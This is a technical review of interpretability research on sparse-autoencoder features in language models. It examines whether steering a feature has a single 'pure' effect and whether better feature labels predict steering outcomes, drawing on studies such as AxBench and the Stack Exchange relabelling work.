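Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, call such features pointer-like. They found them in Gemma 2 2B by giving the model tasks such as continuing a repeated string of random words, and keeping the features active in at least 90% of the examples. In one SAE, deleting the nine features selected for a word-labelling task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting nine similarly active features left it at about 94%. They then deleted features one at a time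 in many contexts. Across all tasks and SAEs, the effect on next-token scores had a consistent direction in only 3 of 239 cases.

Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, were hardly more consistent. Of the 10,632 with enough data to analyse, 25 had one consistent direction, although many more had effects confined to a few directions. If purity required the same words to change everywhere, almost no feature in this study would be pure. A more useful definition lets the description refer to the context, as "repeats the word that came next last time" does, provided that the description predicts the effect in new prompts. Hoang and colleagues didn't test whether such descriptions predict effects in new prompts, so their features may be pure in this looser sense, or they may contribute to other things besides copying.

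Steering strongly enough along any direction makes the text incoherent, which changes almost every measure of the output at once. This loss of fluency isn't a good reason to call a feature impure, because a random direction can cause it too. Steering along a random direction that distorts the activations equally is a better baseline than no steering.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran a random-direction control in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. In Qwen3 1.7B, suppressing three features together turned 7 of 72 completions into text full of placeholders, including recipes with the ingredients missing. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount did this in only 6 of 2,400 completions, so the damage was mostly specific to those features. But the random directions still reduced the text's variety of words by about a third.

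Breakdown in the model's writing is also easy to miss. The usual automatic checks, which test for loops and odd lengths, flagged no problem at some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. At those settings, the labelled concept may appear less often only because the model can no longer write properly.

If two properties appear together in every available text, activations can't show which one the feature tracks, and a label naming either would be equally accurate. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate such properties without further assumptions, though in theory a couple of counterexamples are enough to separate them.

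We can reasonably count the two properties as one until someone finds or writes a text that has only one of them. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong post, gives a small example. The change from "king" to "queen" could be a change from male to female, from a word starting with k to a word starting with q, or from a playing card to the next one down. Testing "man" and "woman" separates gender from the other two.

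Properties that usually occur together can still be separable. A city's main language nearly always matches its country, but we can imagine Paris being in Japan while its people still speak French. The RAVEL benchmark tests edits meant to change one property without changing the others. According to *C$^{2}$R* (2026), the score is the average of how often an edit changes the target property and how often it leaves the others alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, so a middling score can come from an inert feature as well as from an impure one.

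### How finely to divide concepts

In the two-dimensional example, the feature is impure because the list of concepts contains bridges and formality. Suppose the list instead contains "encyclopedic writing about bridges", along (0.8, 0.6), and a second concept at right angles to it, along (−0.6, 0.8). Steering at strength 5 now changes the first concept by 5 and the second by −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. The steering effect is the same as before, but the feature is pure relative to this list.

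Dictionaries also differ in how they divide concepts into features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because training rewards using one active feature instead of two. Amplifying "blue square" promotes blue things and square things, which counts as two effects if the concepts are colours and shapes, but one if they are the nine combinations.

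Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein, for example, into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If amplifying the Einstein feature produced more physics and more German history, a reader could interpret this as two side effects or as the single effect of amplifying Einstein. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives the one correct set of units, and that people should choose a size to suit the task.

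The best division for a model may also not be one people would think of. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe how researchers trained simple classifiers on a model that played the board game Othello. Classifiers that looked for black and white pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while those that looked for "my" pieces and "your" pieces reached 99% accuracy. A direction that flips a piece from "mine" to "yours" would turn black to white on one move and white to black on the next, so it would seem inconsistent to anyone measuring colour.

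This doesn't make purity arbitrary, because it can be measured once someone has fixed the concepts, the contexts and the range of strengths. Mueller and colleagues chose their four concepts before they steered anything, so they couldn't make an impure feature count as pure by inventing a concept to fit it. The choice of concepts can also follow from the purpose. If someone wants a chatbot to mention bridges without changing its tone, bridges and tone are separate concepts, and the feature at (0.8, 0.6) is impure whatever its label.

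## Whether a surprising steering effect shows that a feature is impure

To measure causal purity, researchers need a list of concepts and many steered texts. Most people who steer a feature have only a label, such as "pigeons", and an output that doesn't match it, such as the American Robin. To conclude from these alone that the feature is impure, they must assume four things:

1. The label correctly describes what the feature responds to over its whole range of activations.
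2. If the feature has a single effect, that effect is to promote whatever the feature responds to.
3. Steering acts on the model in the same way as the feature's natural activation.
4. The change in the output comes from this feature's direction and not from general disruption.

If all four assumptions are true, a pure feature labelled "pigeons" would promote pigeons and nothing unrelated, so any other clear effect shows that the feature is impure. (If the output doesn't change at all, the feature is just inert.) But if even one is false, a pure feature can have the same surprising effect.

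Top-activation bias affects only one of the inference's four assumptions, the one about the label. Suppose, for illustration, that each assumption holds for 80% of features, independently of the others. All four then hold for 0.8⁴, or 41%, of features. Labels that fitted every activation would raise this to 0.8³, or 51%, so the inference would still be unsound for about half of all features.

### The label may be wrong

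If a feature fires on all landmarks but is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", any text about the Eiffel Tower that steering produces will look like a side effect. A high score for the label doesn't rule this out, because the score depends on how hard the test was. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, requires a label to also distinguish the feature from similar ones. The right check is therefore full-distribution scoring that includes texts similar to the activating ones on which the feature doesn't fire.

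A high score on an easier test means less because automated label scores can be high even on random structure, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

### What a feature responds to may not be what it causes

The first large steering demonstrations made it natural to expect a feature to promote whatever activates it. Templeton and colleagues describe their steering experiments as a way to establish that features "do have the causal effect we expect them to", and steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the expected effect.

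A label records an association between texts and a feature's activations, while steering is an intervention. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence of association doesn't justify a claim about what an intervention will do. They examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* shows how much the tokens that activate a feature can differ from those it promotes when steered. For each feature, the paper lists the 20 tokens that the decoder direction would promote if later layers didn't change it. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score measures how much more likely the highest-ranked token from the list becomes when the feature is amplified after the words "In my experience,". The paper scores 100 random features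 from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse pattern. Features in the layers between had low scores on both.

One early feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it strongly after "She saw a" made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature could have a single effect, promoting whatever usually follows "primary", even though the result would surprise someone who expected the word itself. A later feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it makes the model write about hair, although none of its top-activating tokens are among the hair words it promotes.

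The output score covers only the 20 listed tokens, so a feature with a low score can still have an effect. An early feature can act on later layers in ways that the list doesn't show.

The best defence of the assumption is that a feature's responses and effects often match. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited images so that a car should stop, and found the features in the driving model that responded most. Amplifying those features tended to change braking in the expected direction. However, the features detect reasons to stop rather than braking, and the researchers predicted the effect from how a car should react to those reasons. The result therefore supports a weaker assumption, that a feature promotes a useful reaction to what it detects. Promoting "school" after "primary" fits this assumption too.

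Other features respond to something the model barely uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared SAE features with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe shifted the probe's reading a lot, but it changed the model's behaviour far less than removing features the model also used.

Even when a feature matters, its label may not name anything it could promote. For the pointer-like features that Hoang and colleagues found, a label such as "completing a rule stated in the prompt" might be accurate, but the word we should expect the feature to promote depends on the prompt.

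### Why activations can't settle the effect

Guo and colleagues proved that, in general, we can't predict what steering will do from a study of activations, however careful.

Natural text shows the model's output only for the activations that text produces, while steering can push the activations in a direction that no text has moved them. Similarly, surveyors who measure the height of the ground at every point along a straight road learn exactly how the road rises and falls, but not how steeply the land slopes to either side.

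In symbols, let H be the model's activations on a prompt and F(H) the output that the later layers produce from them, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Let V be the set of all directions that one can build from differences between naturally occurring activations. Choose one natural activation x₁ and any vector ζ at right angles to V, and define a second possible model:

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$$

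For any natural activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero. The two models therefore give the same output on all natural text, and all statistics of their activations and outputs match.

Steering can still affect them differently. If Δ(H) is the change that an intervention makes to the activations, its average first-order effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\right]$$

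Replacing F with F_ζ adds ū·ζ to this effect, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, we can give the effect any value, positive or negative, by choosing ζ along that part.

For example, suppose two prompts produce the activations (a, b) = (1, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs 2 and 6. The formulas 2a + 5b and 2a − 5b both fit these outputs exactly. Steering by (0, 1) raises the output by 5 under the first formula and lowers it by 5 under the second.

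This result covers correlations, significance tests, probe coefficients and any other statistic of observed activations and outputs. It applies even to a perfect full-distribution label, because such a label describes which texts activate the feature, and those texts are the same for F and F_ζ. Labels written from activations use even less information than the proof allows, because they don't depend on the output. Replacing all the later layers of a model would leave every such label for the earlier features unchanged.

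### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the output varies smoothly with the activations and that the intervention keeps the SAE's error term. It also assumes that F_ζ counts as a possible model. Someone who knew enough about how training shapes the later layers might be able to rule out F_ζ, which would make the effect less uncertain.

The average edit must also lie partly outside V. This was nearly always true in the experiments, because Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most 11. Eleven points can span at most 10 directions, while these models represent each token with between 768 and 4,096 numbers. For the typical feature, more than 99.9% of the steering edit lay outside V.

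With millions of varied texts, V could fill the whole space, and the proof would no longer apply. Some uncertainty would remain, because a curved function can pass through any finite set of points with any slope at each one. To reduce that uncertainty, we would have to assume something about how sharply the output can curve.

Anyone with the model's weights can still check this assumption by measuring the effect, either with gradients or by intervening. One backward pass per prompt (the calculation used in training) computes the gradient, which gives the slope in every direction.

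### Three sources of error

Guo and colleagues also worked out why a prediction based on activations differs from the first-order effect. Their probe is a straight-line fit of the output against the feature's score, which is how far the activation vector at the last token points along the decoder direction. Multiplying the slope of that line by the average change in the score gives the probe's prediction, ρ. The gap has exactly three parts:

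$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual, s, appears when the output is nonlinear, because a line fitted across several prompts then has a different slope from the average of the model's slopes at the individual prompts.

The omitted-variable term, c, appears when other parts of the activations vary along with the feature in natural text. Suppose a coffee feature usually fires together with another feature that makes the model write "coffee". The probe's estimate for the coffee feature then includes the other feature's effect, even though steering with the coffee feature alone does nothing.

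The edit-gradient covariance, e, measures how much the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. It is zero for steering at a fixed strength, but it can be large when researchers delete a feature, because deletion makes a bigger change where the feature is more active.

The paper gives a small example of each. The last column adds the average change that the edit would really cause.

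| Term | Natural activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | −1 and 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| c | (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | The second number | Add 1 to the first number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 and 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the bottom row, the probe matches the real effect but the first-order formula does not. The gradient is also an approximation, so Guo and colleagues had to test it against real interventions.

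### Results on four models

The researchers used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks had short answers and included capitals, languages, birthplaces, occupations, antonyms, the last letters of words, and simple addition and subtraction. The output was always the log-probability of the right answer. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise the probe would mostly have measured differences between answers.

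The main test was to delete one feature at a time and compare the change with both predictions. Among deletions that had any effect, the predictions had the right sign this often:

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe seems to do worse than a coin flip partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It uses only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there, even if the feature matters earlier in the prompt. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all the prompt's tokens. These rarely predicted zero, but the sign of their predictions still differed from the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. The typical prediction was also about 3 to 18 times as large as the first-order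 effect.

With steering at a fixed strength, the typical first-order effect was only 2.8% to 4.6% of what the last-token probe predicted. Errors in the fitted slopes could lower this percentage, but in simulations where those errors were the only cause of the gap, the typical figure was 6.7% to 22.6%.

The gradient also matched the sign of the measured effect for all 380 feature-task pairs that the researchers steered very slightly. This is weak evidence, since a gradient by definition measures the effect of a tiny step. When they steered features by their maximum activation, the gradient still had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of the pairs chosen by a feature-importance method. At five times the maximum, its estimate was off by more than half for most of those pairs. Steering demonstrations often use similar strengths, so a gradient can't replace steering in those cases.

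The difference affects which features people would choose. In 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, the gradient's top-ranked feature had the largest steering response per unit of push, measured at one maximum activation. The same was true of the feature-importance method, which uses only activations and outputs, in 3 combinations, about as many as random choice would get.

The tasks are narrow, and the Llama results come from only 23 feature-task pairs. The study doesn't test written labels or free text, so it doesn't show how often a good label would mislead someone steering with the feature. It also measures only the probability of one answer. A feature may change the probability of "Turkish" exactly as its gradient predicts and still have other effects, so the experiments don't show which features are pure.

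### Steering may not act like natural activation

A feature naturally fires at a limited strength, on particular tokens and alongside other features. Steering often changes all three. A surprising effect may then show that the feature is impure at an unnatural strength, but not whether it is pure in its natural range.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions produce activations unlike any natural ones. Even replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, without steering, had this effect. To show why this matters, the researchers built a small example in which a network assigns an input to class A if at least one of three hidden units is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The researchers took two class B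 inputs and added the average difference between the classes. The network assigned both to class A, as expected, but for one of them only the third unit was active.

So the intervention had the expected result, but by a route that the network never uses naturally. Such a hidden route could equally well produce a surprising result. In an extended version of the example, the edited input stays in class A in some contexts but moves to an unrelated third class in others, even though those context values never have this effect naturally.

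A defender can reply that many unnatural activations are harmless. If the unnatural part of an edit doesn't affect the later layers, it can't have caused the surprising effect. Grant and colleagues accept this, and think testing interventions on a large enough set of inputs is enough for many practical purposes.

Repeating the steering within the feature's natural range, in several contexts, would test whether the surprising effect persists. The effect can change with steering strength, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found for a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. Grant and colleagues also suggest reporting how far the intervention moves the activations from natural ones and looking for units that become active only under the intervention.

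Steering at a modest strength can still produce unnatural activations, because natural activations may lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tried to shift a model's predictions towards a distribution with a different mean. Steering in a straight line tended to push the predictions away from any distribution of the intended kind, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to the target.

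### The change may come from general disruption

Some of the change may come from something other than the chosen feature, such as the SAE's reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that this error will mix with the feature's effect unless researchers add it back. When Hoang and colleagues deleted single features, they instead compared the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, so that the two runs differed only in the feature.

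*SAEs Are Good for Steering* computes output scores by comparing an edited reconstruction with the original model, so the scores include this error. But all the features in a layer share the same SAE and the same prompt, so the error is unlikely to explain why some features score much higher than others.

Steering itself is another source of disruption. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, at strengths typical of real features. Between 40% and 72% of these directions passed the study's test for features with a consistent effect. A few seemed to have a topic, such as "Burdens" or "Simplification".

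Real features had much more coherent effects than random directions. Of the random directions that passed, 69% to 85% had no distinct effect across most groups of prompts, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. A surprising effect that is clear and repeatable is therefore unlikely to be pure disruption, but a vague change in tone might be. A random-direction baseline helps to distinguish disruption from an effect specific to the feature.

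### A bad label doesn't show that the feature is pure

People can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a feature is pure because its badly wrong label seems to explain the surprising steering effect.

Suppose that 40% of features are impure, that half of all labels are bad, and that the two are unrelated. Suppose also that the other three assumptions hold, so that steering is surprising whenever the label is bad or the feature is impure. Only a pure feature with a good label gives no surprise, which happens 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of the time. The chance that a surprising feature is impure is therefore

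$$P(\text{impure} \mid \text{surprise}) = \frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 57\%$$

If we then discover that the label was bad, the surprising effect is no longer evidence about whether the feature is impure, because a bad label would have made the effect surprising either way. The chance of impurity falls from 57% to 40%, the same as before steering, so we have no more reason to think the feature is pure than we did at the start.

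A bad label might even be evidence of impurity. A feature that responds to several unrelated things is hard to describe in a short phrase, and it may also promote several unrelated things. If 40% of all features were impure, and 70% of impure features had bad labels but only 40% of pure ones did, then 28% of all features would be impure with a bad label and 24% would be pure with one. A feature with a bad label would then have a 54% chance of being impure, up from 40%.

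A feature may still be impure even if, after its label is corrected, steering with it again produces what the new label predicts. Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction can reliably control one concept and still have others mixed into it. If someone relabels the pigeon feature "common birds" and checks only that the model writes about common birds, they could miss a simultaneous change in tone or language.

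## Whether better labels predict steering effects

If inaccurate labels cause much of the mismatch between labels and steering effects, then better labels should predict those effects more often. Guo and colleagues' proof means this isn't guaranteed, since even a perfect account of when a feature fires doesn't determine its effect. But better labels could still help in most cases.

### Swapping neurons that share a label

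The first evidence came from neurons and was discouraging. In the audit that put the precision of OpenAI's best labels at 64% and their recall at 50%, Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons carry the concepts in their labels. Their method runs the model on a base prompt b, such as "The year after 2023 is", but gives some neurons the activations they had on a source prompt s, such as "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. The swap succeeds if

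$$\tau\left(M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)\right) = \tau\left(M(s)\right)$$

where M is the model, a(s) is the neurons' activation on the source prompt, and τ picks out the model's answer.

The tasks included converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming capital cities. For each one, the researchers chose neurons in three ways: at random, by GPT-4's labels and their scores, and by how selectively the neurons fired on the relevant words in the test prompts. On most tasks, choosing by label worked about as well as choosing at random. Choosing by labels about numbers worked better than chance, but far worse than choosing by activation.

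So GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to which neurons mattered, but the neurons' activations were a good one. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This suggests that describing more accurately when neurons fire could help predict what they do. However, the activation method had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, and it needed hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

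### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They steered the model towards a concept while it responded to everyday instructions.

A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

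$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, even if the other two are perfect. A feature that does nothing therefore gets the same score as one that fills the answer with the right concept but makes it unreadable. A low average doesn't show whether the labels were wrong, the features had no effect or the steering damaged the text.

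For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best using five instructions and reported the score on five others. The averages over both models were:

| Method | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model in words to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights on texts about the concept | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average activation on texts with the concept, minus the average on texts without it | 0.239 |
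| SAE | Adds the decoder direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 |
| SAE, reselected | Adds the decoder direction of the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

The bottom row is the most direct evidence on whether better labels would help. Wu and colleagues kept each concept but replaced its feature with the one whose activations best separated 72 texts containing the concept from 72 without it. The chance that a text with the concept activated the feature more than a text without it rose from about 70% to 92%. The concept now described the feature's inputs much better, but steering got slightly worse.

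*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem on other tasks. The features whose activations correlate most with a behaviour aren't reliably the best ones for producing it.

Wu and colleagues still think that poor labels partly explain the SAE result, because Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Reselecting the features doesn't rule this out, since the concepts came from the old labels, and a narrow or awkward concept may be hard to work into an answer no matter which feature one uses.

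### The same labels with fewer features

Many features in AxBench may have scored badly because amplifying them does very little. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* tests this by repeating the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B with the same labels, but leaving out features with low output scores. (A feature's output score measures whether amplifying it promotes the tokens that its decoder direction points towards.)

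| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE result in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeat, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Repeat, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Repeat, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA result in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it came from repeating the experiment. Even with all features included, scores were higher in the repeat than in the original, perhaps because the instructions were different or the judge was inconsistent. Within the repeat, the score with the strictest filter was 1.9 times the score with all features at layer 20, and 1.2 times at layer 31.

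That is still a large improvement for a method that changes no labels, and it suggests that inert features caused much of the mismatch in AxBench. However, filtering out those features also removes the concepts attached to them, and those concepts may have been harder than the rest.

Steering a feature with a high output score can still have a surprising effect. Only a few features in the study had both a high input score and a high output score. One of them fires on "contact", but amplifying it made the model write about "lenses". Amplifying another, which fires on "long", produced "term". These features seem to promote words that often appear beside the word they respond to. Labels such as "contact" and "long" could therefore be accurate and still not predict these effects.

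### Relabelling features with Stack Exchange tags

The best evidence that better labels help comes from Jørgensen and Hansen. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. The posts came from eleven of these forums, including ones on cooking, law, physics and sports.

The method first measures the share of a post's tokens on which a feature fires, at any strength above zero. If that share is higher than a threshold τ, the method predicts that the post has a given tag. Comparing the predictions with the real tags gives three counts: tagged posts on which the feature passes the threshold (TP), untagged posts on which it also does (FP), and tagged posts on which it doesn't (FN). The match between feature and tag is then a calibrated F1 score:

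$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here π is the share of posts that really have the tag, and π₀ is a share the researchers choose. The ordinary F1 score has w = 1 and tends to be higher for common tags, so scores for different tags aren't comparable. The calibrated version scores every tag as if it appeared on the same share of posts, π₀. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001.

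Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Then w is about 10, so each untagged post above the threshold counts about ten times as much as it would in ordinary F1. With invented counts for one feature at two thresholds:

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tokens | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 30% of tokens | 40 | 2 | 60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

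Ordinary F1 is higher at the lower threshold, and calibrated F1 is higher at the higher one. The researchers wanted this because users often leave out tags for secondary topics. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having a "Europe" tag, and a feature for Europe shouldn't score much lower for firing there a few times.

This scoring works against top-activation bias because a weak activation counts as much as a strong one, and a tag's score drops sharply if the feature often fires throughout posts without that tag. But the threshold can also exclude posts where the feature fires only occasionally. The new labels therefore describe the posts where the feature fires most often, and may not cover everything that activates it weakly.

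Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best remaining feature-tag pairs. They steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 and rated the answers as in AxBench. With tags from several of the forums, the overall scores were about as high as AxBench's for LoRA, which are close to 0.6 for this model, but prompting remained clearly better.

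The concept rating is more informative here because it is the only one of the three ratings that depends on the label. With Neuronpedia's labels, prompting the model to include the concept earned much higher concept ratings than steering with the feature. Most of that gap disappeared with the new labels. Easier concepts alone wouldn't explain this, because prompting and steering were tested with the same labels.

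Removing the output-score filter made results only modestly worse. So the tags mostly described the steering effects too, even though the method had matched them to features using activations alone. Jørgensen and Hansen found this surprising, since correlation doesn't guarantee causation.

In some individual answers, the steering effect closely matched the feature's new label. When the model was steered with an "alcohol" feature and asked for the French for "good evening", it answered correctly and then advised drinking responsibly. With an "ornithology" feature, it wrote a biography of Walt Disney as a bird who grew up among finches and sparrows.

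The judge gave the Disney answer 0 for including ornithology. It also gave 0 to a "Spain" feature that made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and to an "equipment" feature that turned advice about eco-friendly holidays into advice about shoes. The first two look like mistakes by the judge, or at least very strict readings of the label. The third may be a real mismatch that the label "shoes" would have fixed. All three lower the features' scores equally, so AxBench scores probably overstate how often steering effects are surprising.

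### What changed besides the labels

The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels, because the method also selects features. It kept the 50 best pairs for each forum, while the comparison group was 100 features chosen at random. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave both groups their original Neuronpedia labels, the selected features still steered better, so some of the gain came from choosing better features.

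Selection may also explain why matching features to concepts worked here but not in AxBench. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each of their concepts, including those that no feature represented well, while Jørgensen and Hansen could discard any tag without a good match. The two studies also measured matches differently. AxBench used a feature's strongest activation in each text, so one strong activation was enough, whereas the Stack Exchange method required the feature to fire on many tokens. Counting tokens may be a better way to find features for topics, but neither study compared the two methods.

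Steering strength is another possible explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each feature, from 20 values between 100 and 575, and say AxBench used one value for all features. But in the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues report choosing the best strength for each concept. The two methods probably differ less than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest, though they used 20 instructions per feature instead of 10, which should make their choice of strength more reliable.

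The labels also became simpler. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to write about than a long description of a token pattern. Simpler labels could have raised the overall steering scores too, even if they were no more accurate than the old ones.

The researchers adjusted the labelling method by looking at the concept ratings it produced at layer 32 for seven of the forums. They held out layer 17 and the other four forums, so the results there are a fairer test. The same method failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so its success may depend on the Gemma models or their SAEs.

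### Labels written from the output

A more direct way to predict a feature's effect is to write its label from that effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two versions of this. The first, vocabulary projection, multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores. An explainer model then receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. This method needs no text, but it ignores how later layers would change the direction.

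The second version, TokenChange, includes the later layers. The researchers fixed the feature at a high value while the model read 32 random pieces of text, and gave the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

To test the labels, they had the model continue three short openings, such as "I think", at four steering strengths. They did this for the chosen feature and for two random ones, then asked a judge which of the three sets of texts fitted the label. A judge who guessed would be right 33% of the time. For features in Gemma 2 2B's main activation vectors (its residual stream), the results were:

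| Source of the label | Judge chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Activating text, mostly top examples | 49% |
| Vocabulary projection | 57% |
| TokenChange | 55% |

The usual labels predict steering better than chance, and labels based on the output do better still, but only by 6 to 7 points. Even the best of these three fails for more than 40% of features. Some of these failures may be mistakes by the judge, and others may come from features whose effects are weak or have no simple description.

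Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence helped further. In Gemma, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on this test and on one that checks when the feature fires. So knowing what activates a feature can help predict its output, even when it isn't enough alone. For the feature that responds to business competition and promotes war, a label with both halves would lead a reader to expect "trade war", while either half alone would not.

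Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested labels from a more careful method on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method generates several labels from activating examples and keeps the one with the best simulation score. This raised the score on the test of when neurons fire from 86% to 90%. Labels based on outputs scored only 71% to 74% on that test, but they still predicted steering effects better than the improved labels did.

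The researchers then compared labels from activating text and from vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma features by hand:

- In 41 cases, the two labels were similar.
- In 23, the output label described a more general concept than the input label.
- In another 23, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together.
- In 13, they had no clear connection.

These proportions give some idea of how much wider sampling could help. Where the output label is just more general, weaker activations might reveal the same general concept, as they did when "buffer" turned out to include "Buffy". Wider sampling seems less likely to help in the other 36 cases where the labels differ. For example, one of those features responds to political events and milestones, but its output label is about days, weeks and months. However, the researchers looked only at labels that had passed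 both of their tests, so labels probably disagree more often among features in general.

Paulo and colleagues found further evidence that features with easily described inputs aren't necessarily those with easily described outputs. Their explainer wrote output labels from the tokens that became more likely when they amplified a feature. They then scored each label z by how much more likely another language model thought it was after reading steered text than after reading normal text:

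$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

If a label's probability is 0.001 after normal text and 0.004 after steered text, the difference in log probability is ln 4, or about 1.4. Strong steering can make almost any feature's effect obvious, so the researchers compared features only at strengths that changed the model's predictions by the same amount.

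One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its input label scored only 0.6 on detection.

Intervention scores, which rate labels written from the output, have a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which rate labels written from activating text. A high fuzzing score is therefore no reason to expect a feature's effect to be easy to describe. Because the two scores rate different labels, the correlation doesn't mean that more accurate input labels predict steering worse.

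### A task with known attributes

All these studies rely on a language model to write labels, judge them or both. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, avoided this by using a task where the relevant attributes are known. They prompted GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The three attributes of each sentence are the name that should come next, the repeated name and the order in which the two names first appear.

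The researchers first built a reference dictionary from the attributes themselves. For example, the direction for "the next name is Mary" is the average activation on sentences where that is true, minus the average on all sentences. Subtracting John's direction and adding Mary's should change the next name from John to Mary and leave the other two attributes unchanged. They counted an edit as accurate if the model produced the same next word as when they inserted the real activation from a sentence with the new attribute.

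They then made the same edits with SAE features, choosing the features in two ways. In the first, they used labels, removing the active feature that best matched the old attribute and adding the feature that best matched the new one, according to an F1 score that counted activations of any strength. In the second, they ignored labels and chose whichever features brought the activation vector closest to its target.

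An edit could succeed by replacing nearly everything in the activation vector. If an SAE had one feature for every combination of the three attributes, exchanging two of its features would always work, but no feature would represent one attribute alone. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed.

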